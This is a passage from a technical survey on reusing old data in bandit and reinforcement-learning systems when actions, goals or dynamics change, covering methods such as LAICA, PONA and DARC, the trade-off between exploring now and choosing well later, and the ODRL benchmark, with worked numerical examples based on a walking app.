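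Leaving features out also reduces noise. In a simulation with 20 two-valued features, Saito and Joachims's method had the smallest error when it ignored four of them, although all 20 affected the reward. In another simulation, up to 900 of 1,000 actions were missing from the old data. The method stayed accurate when it had the true weights. With estimated weights, it was usually more accurate than the standard methods, but it fell further behind the true-weight version as more actions were missing.

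Another test of the method used 100,000 records from an online fashion shop with 240 items. The method was more accurate than IPS in about 80% of 150 resampled datasets when features were selected automatically, and about as accurate as IPS when they were not. The old policy in this test chose items uniformly at random, so every item could appear in the logs. The result supports using embeddings to reduce noise, but the test did not cover predictions for new items.

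An algorithm can also learn the embedding. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes it from the intermediate outputs of a model trained to predict rewards. This can work for a new message only if the model calculates the embedding from the message's description, because if it learned a separate embedding for each old message, it would have none for the new one. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) puts the assumed similarity into a prior, so results for one action also shift the estimates for related actions.

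### New combinations of familiar features

Sometimes a new message combines familiar features in a new way. Suppose short friendly messages get 30% of users to walk, long friendly ones 20% and short formal ones 25%. If the effects of length and tone simply add, a long formal message should get 25% + 20% − 30% = 15% of users to walk. But if users who like a formal tone also like detail, the true rate could be much higher. The three old rates fit the additive model perfectly whatever the fourth rate is, so they can't be used to test the model.

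*Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption for a chosen group of features. These features may interact in any way, as long as the old policy tried every combination of them for every type of user. The remaining features must have additive effects, and the old policy must have tried each of their values. The method can therefore learn how length and time of day interact if the old data contain all the combinations. But if the new message is the first to be both long and formal, the method has to assume that length and tone do not interact.

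The PONA algorithm improves a policy in small steps. The direction of each step is a weighted average of two estimates, one based on the feature model and a doubly robust one based on results for old actions. Putting more weight on the feature model makes the policy choose new actions more often. The team can also set a minimum share for new actions.

The researchers tested PONA in a simulation with 243 actions and on KuaiRec, a dataset from a video app. KuaiRec has data for almost every combination of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, so the results for some actions can be hidden during training and then used to judge the policy. The researchers grouped the videos into 117 actions by tags and categories, and defined the reward as the time a user watched divided by the length of the video.

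In both tests, PONA earned about as much total reward as the doubly robust method, which never chose a new action. On KuaiRec, PONA also chose better new actions than a regression on the same features. The regression and a purely additive method did no better than choosing among the new actions at random. Trying new actions therefore had little immediate effect on total reward, and in a real deployment it would produce the missing data about those actions.

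PONA's performance fell when the simulation included interactions among all five features, but it fell less than the feature model's did alone. PONA uses held-out data to choose the weight between its two estimates, and here it gave more weight to the doubly robust estimate. In practice, held-out old records contain no results for new actions either, so a team cannot use them to check directly whether the chosen new actions are good.

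### The lifelong MDP

A new action can also affect the state in ways similar to old ones. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) models this as a lifelong MDP whose action set grows from time to time while its states, rewards and transition dynamics stay the same. Each action corresponds to a point e in a space that the algorithm does not observe. Rewards depend only on the state, so an action matters only through the states it leads to.

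The model assumes that nearby actions have similar effects. For any state s and any two actions at points e and e′,

Σ |P(s′|s, e) − P(s′|s, e′)| ≤ ρ · ‖e − e′‖,

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. With ρ = 1, two actions at a distance of 0.1 have next-state probabilities whose absolute differences add up to at most 0.1.

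This limits how much a system can lose by having only some of the possible actions. Let ε be the largest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one, R the largest size of a reward and γ the discount factor. Then the best policy with the available actions earns less than the best policy with all possible actions by at most

γρεR/(1 − γ)².

The bound follows from taking the best policy with all actions and replacing each of its choices with the nearest available action. Each replacement changes the next-state probabilities by at most ρε in total, and the formula adds up the effects of these changes on later rewards. With ρ = R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99. The loss could never exceed 20 in the first case or 200 in the second, so the guarantee is much weaker when distant rewards matter.

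Chandak and colleagues define ε by the spacing of the available actions, but the proof needs the distance from every possible action to the nearest available one. If all the available messages are minor variants of one another, their spacing is small, yet a very different message might do far better. If new actions keep arriving from all parts of the space, ε and the possible gain from further additions both shrink to zero. This is a reason to build on the existing policy instead of starting afresh, but it does not identify which new action is worth using.

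### A policy in two parts

An ordinary neural-network policy has one output for each action, so its structure has to change whenever the team adds an action. Chandak and colleagues split the policy into two parts. The first takes the state and outputs a point in a learned action space. The second, the map, converts that point into an available action. Only the map needs new parameters when the action set grows.

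The algorithm trains the map together with a third component, an inverse model. The inverse model takes a state and the next state and estimates the point that represents the action that led from one to the other. The map then turns this estimate into an action. The algorithm adjusts both until they usually recover the action it took. Actions with similar effects end up at nearby points. This training doesn't use rewards, so it usually needs far less data than learning a policy.

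The full method, LAICA, repeats four steps whenever new actions arrive:

1. Keep all the components from before and add parameters to the map for the new actions.
2. Take random actions from the enlarged set and record each state, action and next state.
3. Train the map and the inverse model on these records.
4. Hold the map fixed and use rewards to improve the part that chooses points.

If the map is imperfect, the bound gains a second term and becomes γ(ρε + δ)R/(1 − γ)², where δ measures how much the effects of the recovered actions differ from those of the actions taken.

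In step 2, the algorithm learns about a new action from fresh data and uses the old data to learn which changes of state lead to higher long-run rewards. Suppose a walking app has learned that users walk more when they are rested and not annoyed. It then only needs to observe how a new message changes those states, and doesn't have to wait for the message's effect on long-run rewards. However, the app has to record such states and send new messages at random for a while. The method doesn't work in bandit problems, because actions there have no effect on later states.

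### Experiments with a growing action set

Chandak and colleagues tested LAICA on a maze with 256 possible moves and on two recommendation tasks from Adobe, where some of the researchers worked. One task was to recommend a series of video tutorials from a collection of 1,498, and the other was to suggest the next tool in editing software with 1,843 tools. For these two tasks, they built simulators of user behaviour from 29 million clicks on tutorials and 1.75 billion uses of tools. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes changing catalogues as a classic problem in marketing.

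The experiments with LAICA divided the actions at random into five equal sets and made one more set available at each change. To update the map after each change, LAICA recorded 500 random runs in the maze, or samples from 2,000 random runs in the recommendation tasks. One baseline relearned everything from scratch after each change. The other kept its policy and added outputs for the new actions, which preserved its old performance but made little use of those actions. Over 10 trials, the better version of LAICA performed almost twice as well as either baseline on every task.

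LAICA was already ahead before the first change, so part of its advantage came from learning faster with many actions rather than from reusing what it had learned. The actions were divided at random, so the new ones resembled the old ones on average. A real team may add tutorials on a subject the old ones never covered, and Chandak and colleagues do not expect LAICA to work well when new actions are unrelated to earlier ones.

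### Learning how to explore

An algorithm can also use old data to learn how to explore, even if the data contain no information about a particular new action. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2023) trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on records of other algorithms learning. The transformer predicts the next action from the history so far. It can then improve at a new task as its own history grows, without any change to its weights.

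Earlier versions had a fixed output for each action and failed when the actions changed. The new version, Headless-AD, gives every action a random vector and draws new vectors at each training step, so the network cannot memorise what a vector means and has to infer from the history what each action does. The network receives the vectors for all available actions and outputs a vector of its own, and the system then chooses an action with a similar vector.

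Headless-AD trained on bandits with 4 to 20 actions and was tested with up to 50. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and Thompson sampling scores 1, it scored 0.97 with 20 actions and 1.02 with 50. Without the list of available actions, its score with 50 actions fell to 0.55. In a grid world where each action was a sequence of three moves, it trained on 50 sequences and maintained its performance on 75 unseen ones.

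Only a way of learning carries over here, so the system must still try each new action on users, who are affected if it works badly. Sinii and colleagues warn that the system might take harmful actions before it learns to avoid them. They also kept the action set fixed during each test, so the results do not cover actions added during a deployment.

### When new actions keep arriving

Trying every new action is practical if a relaunch adds five messages, but not if users keep adding content. *Ballooning Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ghalme, Dhamal and colleagues, 2020) studies a bandit in which one new action can arrive before every decision, as when a website chooses which answer to a question to show first while users keep posting answers. Regret compares the algorithm's performance with that of the best action available at each moment. An ordinary UCB algorithm tries every new action at least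 once, so it may spend every decision trying new actions and never use what it has learned.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid regret proportional to the number of decisions if the best action is equally likely to arrive at any time. In their example, one action is better than all the others, which are equally good. An algorithm that tries only a small share of the actions will probably miss the best one, while one that tries most of them uses too many decisions on inferior actions, because it needs several results to judge each.

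Lower regret is possible if the best action tends to arrive early. If the probability that it arrives after decision t is at most e^(−λt), the BL-MOSS algorithm reduces regret to order √(T·log(2λT)/(2λ)) by considering only the first arrivals. With λ = 0.01 and T = 100,000, it considers about the first 290 actions and has at most about a 5% chance of missing the best one. If the probability falls only as t^(−β), regret is of order T^((1+β)/(1+2β)), or T^(2/3) for β = 1.

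Ghalme and colleagues cite evidence that users with high reputations answer quickly on question-and-answer sites, so the best answers plausibly arrive early there. This is less plausible for a team that studies its results before writing new messages, since later messages may well be better. Such a team should not ignore late arrivals, and it does not need to, because each launch adds only a few.

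Known similarities can reduce the number of actions that need testing. In *Graph Feedback Bandits on Similar Arms* (2025), the algorithm is given information about which actions have similar mean rewards, so it need not separately test a new action that is close to one it has already tested. A team could likewise skip testing a message that differs by one word from a tested one, but it would again be relying on an assumption, in this case that the two messages have similar mean rewards.

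### Fresh results against stale ones

Once a new action has some results, the team has to compare them with those of the old actions, and reusing old data can then mislead in another way. Suppose the old message gets 50% of users to walk in the first deployment and 40% in the second, perhaps because the second takes place in winter. The new message, available only in the second, gets 45%. It is better by 5 percentage points, but pooling the old message's results can hide this:

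| Results used for the old message | Old message | New message | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second deployment only | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Both, equal samples | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Both, nine times as many from the first | 0.49 | 0.45 | −0.04 |

If response rates rise between deployments instead, the same mistake makes a new message look better than it is. In the winter example, the error arises because winter lowers the response to both messages, but only the old message's average includes results from before winter.

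*Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (2020) considers logs in which actions 1, 2 and 3 were available in one batch and 1, 2 and 4 in the next. Together, the batches cover a policy that uses all four actions, which neither batch covers alone. But comparing actions 3 and 4 directly is fair only if conditions were the same in both batches.

Medical statisticians face this problem in platform trials, which compare several treatments with a shared control and can add a treatment midway. Patients who received the control before a treatment was added are that treatment's non-concurrent controls. They may differ from later patients, for example because ordinary care has improved or the trial has started recruiting people who are less ill.

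Pooling the old message's results from both deployments reduces noise but adds bias if its response rate has changed. Suppose each deployment has n results per action, each with variance σ². The estimated difference between the new and old messages has a variance of 2σ²/n if the team uses only the second deployment, and 1.5σ²/n if it pools. The bias from pooling is half the change in the old message's response rate. For n = 400 and σ = 0.5, pooling reduces the expected squared error only if that change is below about 3.5 percentage points.

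Pooling can also produce false discoveries. Suppose the old message's rate rises from 40% to 50% in the second deployment, where the new message also gets 50%. With n = 400, a conventional test on the pooled data at the 5% level would give a significant result in favor of the new message about 37% of the time. With n = 4,000, this would happen almost every time.

### Correcting for a time trend

A common correction is a regression with one term for each action and one for each period, which assumes that the passage of time changes the response to every action by the same amount. If the old message is the only action present in both deployments, this correction doesn't help, because the regression uses all the information in the old message's earlier results to estimate how conditions differed in the first deployment. The comparison with the new message then depends entirely on data from the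 second deployment.

A third message that runs in both deployments makes the earlier results useful, because the change in its rate gives a separate estimate of the trend. Adding this change to the old message's earlier rate gives a second estimate of the old message's current rate. This estimate has three times the variance of the direct estimate from the second deployment, so the best combination weights it ¼ and the direct estimate ¾. The variance of the comparison between the new and old messages then falls from 2σ²/n to 1.75σ²/n, half the reduction that pooling would give. More messages that run in both deployments would bring it closer to 1.5σ²/n.

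The correction fails when trends differ between actions. If the third message's rate stays the same while the old message's falls from 50% to 40%, the corrected estimate of the old message's current rate is

¾ × 0.40 + ¼ × 0.50 = 0.425,

and the new message's gain appears to be 2.5 points instead of 5. The trend must also have the assumed form. If winter reduces every response rate by a fifth, a third message that started at 25% loses 5 points while the old message loses 10. The trends are then equal in proportion but not in percentage points, and the apparent gain is 3.75 points. A regression on the logarithms of the rates would fit this case.

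The data give only a weak check on these assumptions. With σ = 0.5 and 400 results per message in each deployment, the difference between the two messages' trends has a standard error of 5 points, as large as the gain the team is trying to detect. If the team can justify a bound on the bias in the old message's earlier results, it can use those results with a penalty, as MIN-UCB does. Otherwise, it is safer to compare the messages within the second deployment.

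Even results from the same deployment may not be comparable if a learning algorithm changes how often it sends each message. Suppose two equally good messages each get 50% of users to walk in the first half of the deployment and 40% in the second. If 80% of the old message's uses fall in the first half and 80% of the new message's in the second, the old message averages 48% and the new one 42%. The team can avoid this error by comparing the messages within short periods, or by weighting each result by one over the algorithm's probability of choosing that message at the time.

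### Removed actions

When a team drops an action, as the HeartSteps team has done, it can still use its data on the remaining actions. In an MDP, however, it has to recalculate any stored long-run values that assume the dropped action will still be available. Chandak and colleagues suggest that their map could also replace a removed action with the available one whose effects are most similar.

The dropped action's records still help estimate the effects of features it shares with other actions, and they become directly useful again if the action returns. *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies MDPs in which the available actions vary from episode to episode but the rewards and transition dynamics stay the same, so an action's earlier results remain valid however long it has been unavailable. In a real system, conditions may have changed in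 the meantime, and the team would have no recent results for that action to check whether they had.

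## Theory: exploring now for a later deployment

A team can prevent some gaps in its old data by planning ahead while collecting it. Algorithms designed to earn the most reward tend to create such gaps because they stop trying actions that look inferior. Suppose message 1 gets 50% of users to walk and message 2 gets 25%. In the long run, the most efficient reliable algorithms send message 2 about (log T)/0.13 times in T decisions, or about 70 times in the first 10,000 decisions and only about 35 more in the next 990,000. This makes sense while walks are the goal and users respond as before. If the goal or the users' responses change, the team has very little data on message 2.

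### The conflict in an unchanged problem

Earning reward now and choosing well later conflict to some extent even if the environment stays the same. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) prove in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* that the lower an algorithm's cumulative regret, the higher its simple regret must be. If an algorithm tries all actions equally often, simple regret falls exponentially with the number of decisions, T. With UCB, which tries each inferior action only about log T times, simple regret falls no faster than a power of T. For small or moderate T, however, algorithms with low cumulative regret can also have lower simple regret.

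Which aim matters more depends on the application. Bubeck and colleagues contrast trials for a severe disease, where every poor treatment harms a patient, with tests of a skin cream, where only the quality of the product finally sold matters.

The conflict is milder for worst-case guarantees. *Proportional Response* (Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues, 2023) gives a contextual bandit algorithm that nearly achieves the best worst-case rates for both cumulative regret (√T) and simple regret (1/√T). A parameter ω, between 1 and the number of actions, can make the algorithm explore more. In problems where one action is clearly best for each type of user, this improves the guarantee on simple regret by a factor of up to √ω but worsens the one on cumulative regret by the same factor. For example, setting ω to 4 can halve the bound on simple regret and double the bound on cumulative regret. The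 paper proves that some such tradeoff is unavoidable.

An algorithm can achieve both worst-case rates together because tests that lose more reward are also more informative. Testing an action that is much worse than the best loses a lot of reward, but a few results are enough to reject it. An action that is almost as good needs many tests, but each loses little reward.

### When people change the task

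*The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting* (Xu, Zhang and Murphy, 2024) shows that this tie no longer holds when people change the task between deployments. In the paper's model, each action in the first deployment produces several outcomes, such as whether the user walks and whether they open the app the next day. A known formula turns these outcomes into a reward. Before the second deployment, people may change the formula or the set of allowed policies. The outcomes still depend on users and actions in the same way, so every old record remains valid.

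The team uses the old records to choose one fixed policy for the second deployment. Xu and colleagues explain that teams often deploy a fixed policy because an algorithm that learns during deployment needs costly infrastructure and monitoring. Xu and colleagues judge the first deployment by cumulative regret and the second by simple regret.

Their proof uses pairs of worlds that differ only in an outcome that does not yet count. Here is one such pair, applied to the walking app:

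| Message | Users who walk, both worlds | Open the app next day, world A | Open the app next day, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The first deployment rewards walks, so message 1 is better in both worlds. The second rewards next-day use, so message 1 is better in world A and message 2 in world B. An efficient algorithm collects about 70 results for message 2, which gives a standard error of about 0.06, larger than the 0.05 difference the team needs to detect. If the team picks the message with the higher observed rate of next-day use, it chooses wrongly about 20% of the time. After a million decisions, it still chooses wrongly about 15% of the time.

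The general argument has four steps.

1. Sending message 2 n times costs 0.25n walks, so n is four times the cumulative regret.
2. As in Cheung and Lyu's impossibility proof, only the n results for message 2 can show which world the app is in.
3. These results cannot reliably show whether a difference of about 1/√n is positive or negative. The set of possible worlds includes pairs with a difference of that size.
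4. Worst-case simple regret is therefore at least of order 1/√n, which is the same order as 1/√(cumulative regret).

The product of simple regret and the square root of cumulative regret therefore cannot fall below some constant. In the unchanged problem, the corresponding limit applies to the product of simple regret and cumulative regret. An algorithm with the usual √T cumulative regret can test message 2 only about √T times, so its simple regret after the change is at least of order T^(−1/4), whereas pure exploration would achieve T^(−1/2). For 10,000 decisions, these are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Halving simple regret takes 16 times as much data at the slower rate and four times as much at the faster one.

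A change in the allowed policies has the same effect. Suppose the first version of the app cannot use the weather, and message 2 is worse on average, so the algorithm learns to avoid it. If the next version can use the weather, the team needs to know whether message 2 works better on rainy days, but it has few results for that message.

### How much to explore

The remedy that Xu and colleagues analyse is to choose an action uniformly at random in a fraction α of decisions and follow an ordinary bandit algorithm in the rest. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the numbers of actions and user types, cumulative regret is then of order αT and simple regret of order 1/√(αT). If the chosen policy will make T′ later decisions, the total loss is about

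αT + T′/√(αT).

The two terms are equal when αT = T′^(2/3), so this is roughly the right number of random actions. It depends on the length of the later deployment, but not on that of the current one. This leads to three cases:

- If T is at most T′^(2/3), the current deployment is too short for that many random actions, so all its actions should be random.
- If T is between T′^(2/3) and T′^(4/3), the rate should be α = T′^(2/3)/T.
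- If T is above T′^(4/3), the later deployment matters so little that no extra exploration is needed.

With 50,000 later decisions, the thresholds are about 1,360 and 1.84 million.

| Decisions now | Rate of random actions | Number of random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 1,360 |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | 1,360 |
| 2,000,000 | none extra | none extra |

In the example with two messages and 10,000 decisions, a rate of 0.14 means sending message 2 about 680 times instead of 70, which loses about 150 more walks. The chance of choosing the wrong message for the second deployment falls from 20% to below 1%. A wrong choice would lose 2,500 next-day uses over 50,000 decisions, so the expected later loss falls from about 500 to 15. If the team values a walk and a next-day use equally, the exploration prevents a much larger loss than it causes.

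Even in a very long deployment, it is safer to explore at a rate of 1/√T than not at all, because the theorem covers only exploration rates of at least that order. An efficient algorithm would send message 2 only about 110 times in 2 million decisions. Over that many decisions, a rate of 1/√T makes about one action in 1,400 random and adds at most about 1,400 to the regret, which is of the same order as the usual √T guarantee.

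The constants also matter. The upper bound on simple regret grows in proportion to the number of user types times the number of actions, while the lower bound depends on neither. With 10 user types and four actions, that is a factor of 40, so a rate of 0.14 is only a starting point for simulation.

### Simulations

Xu and colleagues ran two simulations, changing the allowed policies in one and the reward in the other. With UCB alone, regret per decision in the first task shrank over time, but simple regret in the second task stayed constant. When the algorithm chose at random in 10% of decisions, simple regret in the second task approached zero, but regret per decision in the first task levelled off above zero.

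The simulations use parameters chosen to resemble the worlds in the proof, so they confirm that the conflict can occur but do not show how often it would. If the new goal favours the same actions as the old one, the first algorithm has already collected data on those actions.

### Changed responses and longer sequences

If users' responses also change between deployments, no amount of old data can guarantee that a fixed policy will be good. Xu and colleagues therefore assume a bound B on the change in mean rewards, summed over the actions, and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose message 1 is better by g in the old data. If B is less than g, message 1 remains better. Otherwise, the safest policy sends message 1 with probability (B + g)/(2B). With g = 0.1 and B = 0.2, this probability is 75%, and the worst-case expected loss per decision is 0.075, compared with 0.1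 for always sending message 1.

To calculate this probability, the team needs to estimate g accurately, which requires enough data on the inferior message. The same trade-off with cumulative regret then applies to any loss beyond the unavoidable 0.075.

An algorithm that keeps learning can correct its choices after a change in its environment, but only if it detects the change. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) consider rewards that change abruptly during a deployment. They prove that a policy whose regret grows only as log T when rewards stay fixed can have regret of at least order T/log T when they change, because it tries inferior actions too rarely to detect that one has improved.

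Data from several earlier rounds may not solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues construct a sequence of tasks in which the allowed actions change and rewards follow a small neural network. The number of tasks grows exponentially with the network's width. A UCB-type algorithm loses at least a fixed amount of reward in every task, however long the earlier ones were. A fixed loss is small in a long deployment, but past data may never remove it. Gazi and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied these trade-offs in bandits, and that how the trade-offs extend to MDPs remains an open question.

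### Who bears the cost

Exploration often gives some people worse actions to collect data that benefits others. Gazi and colleagues describe how, in a health trial, cumulative regret reflects the welfare of participants, while the quality of the policy learned afterwards affects the wider population. The formula for α adds the two losses, so it treats a walk lost by a current user as equal to one gained by a later user. A team might reasonably give current users more weight, particularly if those users have not agreed to take part in an experiment, and this would lower the exploration rate.

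A small test before launch limits how many people are affected. *On the Benefits of Free Exploration for Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) treats exploration in a beta version as causing little or no loss, because most users never see it. The testers are still affected, and volunteers may respond differently from other users.

Another approach sets a minimum acceptable level of performance. The method in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) starts with a cautious policy and updates it a few times. If the early policies exceed the minimum by a wide margin, later ones may explore more. This caps the total loss but delays collecting data on new actions.

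### A fixed minimum of randomisation

Che and McInerney (2025) report in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* that exploration rates in recommendation systems are often ad hoc or based on historical precedent. Their method calculates a schedule of rates that minimises expected regret under a prior, given how many users will arrive between updates. In their experiments, this schedule matched or beat the best simple rule in each setting. But a schedule that minimises regret within one deployment doesn't account for the value of its data to the next, so the team has to add that value to the objective or set a minimum exploration rate.

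*Power Constrained Bandits* (Yao, Brunskill and colleagues, 2020) argues that health studies should keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Researchers can then use the data to detect whether an intervention works, evaluate other policies, and answer questions they have not yet thought of. HeartSteps has used such limits.

These limits on probabilities make regret grow in proportion to T, the number of decisions. If message 2 always has a probability of at least 0.1, at least 250 walks are lost over 10,000 decisions and 2,500 over 100,000. Yao and colleagues tested limits of this kind in 1,000 simulated studies based on HeartSteps, each with 20 users over 90 days. The learning algorithms missed the target of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect when they ran without limits, but roughly met or exceeded it with limits. For one algorithm, the limits reduced each user's steps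 by about 100 a day.

The minimum can be lower in a larger study. Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, derive a formula for messages that lose their effect with repeated use and recover it after a break. For two messages, leaving out a term for each user's unknown initial state, the minimum probability is

2σ²(z₁ + z₂)²/(NTΔ²),

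where N users each face T decisions, Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the acceptable error rates. With σ = 0.5, Δ = 0.05, a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection, it is 0.17 for 10,000 decisions in total and 0.017 for 100,000. In both cases the team gets about 1,700 results for each message.

If the team expects only the goal to change, a fixed number of random actions is enough, because early results remain valid. If users' responses drift, results from the first month may be outdated by the relaunch. The team then has to spread random actions over the whole deployment, which favours a constant minimum rate of random actions. This minimum should apply only to actions that are acceptable for the user at that moment, since a prompt to walk is dangerous for someone who is driving. The team should also record the probability of each action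 at the time of the decision so that it can reweight the results later.

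## Controlled experiments: old experience after the environment changes

Most controlled experiments on reusing old data involve simulated robots, because a simulator lets researchers weaken gravity or lock a joint while keeping everything else the same. The algorithms use neural networks, and few of the guarantees in the previous sections apply to them.

### Experience replay

Experience replay is the standard way for a neural network to reuse data. The system stores each transition in a buffer as a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. At each training step it draws a random batch from the buffer and moves its estimate of each action's long-run value, Q(s, a), towards

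r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor and a′ is the action that the current policy would choose in s′. Consecutive transitions are very similar, which makes training unstable, and random draws avoid this. They also remind the network of states it has not visited recently. An ordinary buffer is first-in, first-out, so when it is full, each new transition replaces the oldest.

The formula does not depend on which policy chose a, so transitions from an earlier policy remain usable. But if the transition dynamics have changed, the s′ in the formula is where the action used to lead, so training moves the estimate towards the action's old value.

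### Equal shares of old and new data

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* that a standard algorithm needs only a few changes to make good use of old data. Their version, RLPD, draws half of every batch from the old data and half from the new. It rescales the value network's intermediate outputs (layer normalisation), which prevents extreme value estimates for actions missing from the data. It also trains ten value networks instead of the usual two and makes more updates per new transition.

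On 21 simulated tasks, with 10 runs each, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods. The largest gain was a factor of 2.5, on a task where a robot hand opens a door. Putting a large amount of mediocre old data into the same buffer as the new data helped at first but limited later progress. Drawing equal shares of old and new data did not limit it, and the exact share mattered little.

In these experiments the environment never changed. After a change, sampling old and new data in equal shares limits the harm from old data but does not remove it. Suppose an action accounts for 1% of a million old records and 4% of 10,000 new ones. Old records would make up 96% of the training examples for that action in a single pool, but 20% with equal shares. If the action's value has fallen from 10 to 0, the estimate with equal shares settles near 2, leaving aside errors in the values of later states.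 More new data will not correct this as long as the percentages stay the same, whereas the best weight on a biased old mean falls towards zero as new data accumulate.

### Changing the rewards to allow for new dynamics

Most current methods for changed dynamics build on ideas from 2020 to 2023. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that can practise cheaply in an old environment, the source, but has little experience of the target. Their method, DARC, trains in the source and adds a correction to each reward:

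Δr = log p_target(s′|s, a) − log p_source(s′|s, a).

The correction is zero for a transition that is equally likely in both environments. It is negative for one that is common in the source but rare in the target, so the learner avoids strategies that work only in the source.

The formula is derived from the requirement that the policy's trajectories in the source resemble those of a good policy in the target. Eysenbach and colleagues formalise this with a desired distribution, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to its probability under the target dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. They minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the policy's trajectories in the source and this desired distribution. This is equivalent to maximising the total of r + Δr, plus a bonus for varied actions.

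Estimating the transition probabilities themselves is difficult for a robot with many joints, so DARC trains two classifiers instead. The first sees s, a and s′ and estimates the probability q₁ that the transition came from the target. The second sees only s and a and estimates a probability q₂. By Bayes' rule,

Δr = log(q₁/(1 − q₁)) − log(q₂/(1 − q₂)).

If q₁ is 0.1 and q₂ is 0.5, Δr is −2.2, which is a penalty. If both are 0.1, Δr is zero. In that case, the target data contain few examples of that state and action, but the next state provides no evidence that the dynamics have changed. Without the second classifier, the method would penalize poor coverage as if it were a change in dynamics, and it performed considerably worse in a test with only the first classifier.

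Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on four tasks with simulated robots. They disabled a joint in a different robot for each of three tasks, and for the fourth they put an obstacle in the way of one of those robots instead. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or exceeded the final performance of an algorithm that learned only in the target, while using 5 to 10 times less target data. The simpler method of training in the source and then continuing in the target worked as well as DARC on two tasks. On the easiest task, learning only in the target also worked as well when the algorithm made ten times as many updates per transition, so more training on new data may provide some of the apparent benefit of old data.

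DARC's guarantee assumes that the best target policy would get about as much reward in the source as in the target. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) reports that this assumption can fail when the dynamics change a lot, and that DARC's performance then drops significantly. The guarantee also requires every transition that is possible in the target to be possible in the source. A repair or upgrade can break this condition. For example, a robot cannot learn to use a working joint by practicing with that joint locked. DARC also keeps collecting data in the source as its policy improves. A team that has redeployed its system usually cannot collect more source data, because it has old records but no access to the old environment.

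### Weighting and filtering old transitions

H2O deals with a different case, in which the team has fixed records from the real environment and an inaccurate simulator that can generate unlimited data. As *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (2025) explains, H2O multiplies the training error on each simulated transition by

p_real(s′|s, a)/p_simulator(s′|s, a).

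This ratio equals e^Δr when the real environment is the target, and H2O estimates it with the same kind of classifiers that DARC uses. The transition with Δr = −2.2 would get a weight of 0.11. H2O also lowers its value estimates for simulated data where the simulator seems inaccurate.

Such ratios are often unstable, and importance weighting performed poorly in Eysenbach and colleagues' tests. *H2O+* (2023) argues that H2O is too cautious, so further learning must first correct its underestimates, and that its measure of the mismatch takes a lot of computation and is prone to error. Another option is to correct the simulator. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024) tests HyMOPO, which learns the difference between the simulator's prediction and the recorded outcome and adds it to later predictions. The real data are then needed only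 for learning the simulator's errors, not the whole dynamics.

A third approach discards old transitions that would mislead the learner about values in the target. VGDF, which Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024) include in their *ODRL* benchmark, uses target data to train seven models of the new dynamics. It then compares the long-run value implied by each old transition with the value implied by the models' predictions, and trains on the 25% of old transitions for which the two values are closest. A transition that now leads somewhere else can still be useful if the new state is about as valuable as the old one. However, the models need enough target data to be accurate, and accuracy is hard to achieve for complex movements. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) combines this value test with a test for similar dynamics.

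*Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DmC, a method that measures how far each old transition lies from its nearest neighbours in the old and new datasets and gives more weight to those that fit the new data. DmC uses no classifiers or dynamics models, but it does train a generative model to produce additional transitions that resemble the new data. With only a few thousand new transitions, the distances may reflect poor coverage rather than changed dynamics, since an old transition can be far from all the new data just because the robot has not yet returned to that state.

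### The ODRL benchmark

Until 2024, researchers usually tested each method in environments they had built themselves, so the results were hard to compare. ODRL provides 122 shared tasks with changed dynamics:

| What changes | Number of tasks | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Friction or gravity for four walking robots | 32 | 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the original |
| Range of a joint in those robots | 24 | Three levels, such as a hip range of ±30° cut to ±24°, ±15° or ±6° |
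| Size of a body part in those robots | 24 | Three levels, such as legs at 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 of their size |
| Layout of a maze | 18 | Different walls, with the same start and goal |
| Finger movement or finger size of a robot hand | 24 | One half, one quarter or one eighth |

In the main comparison, Lyu and colleagues gave each algorithm a million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target. They ran each algorithm five times per task on a selection of tasks. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert policy trained in the target.

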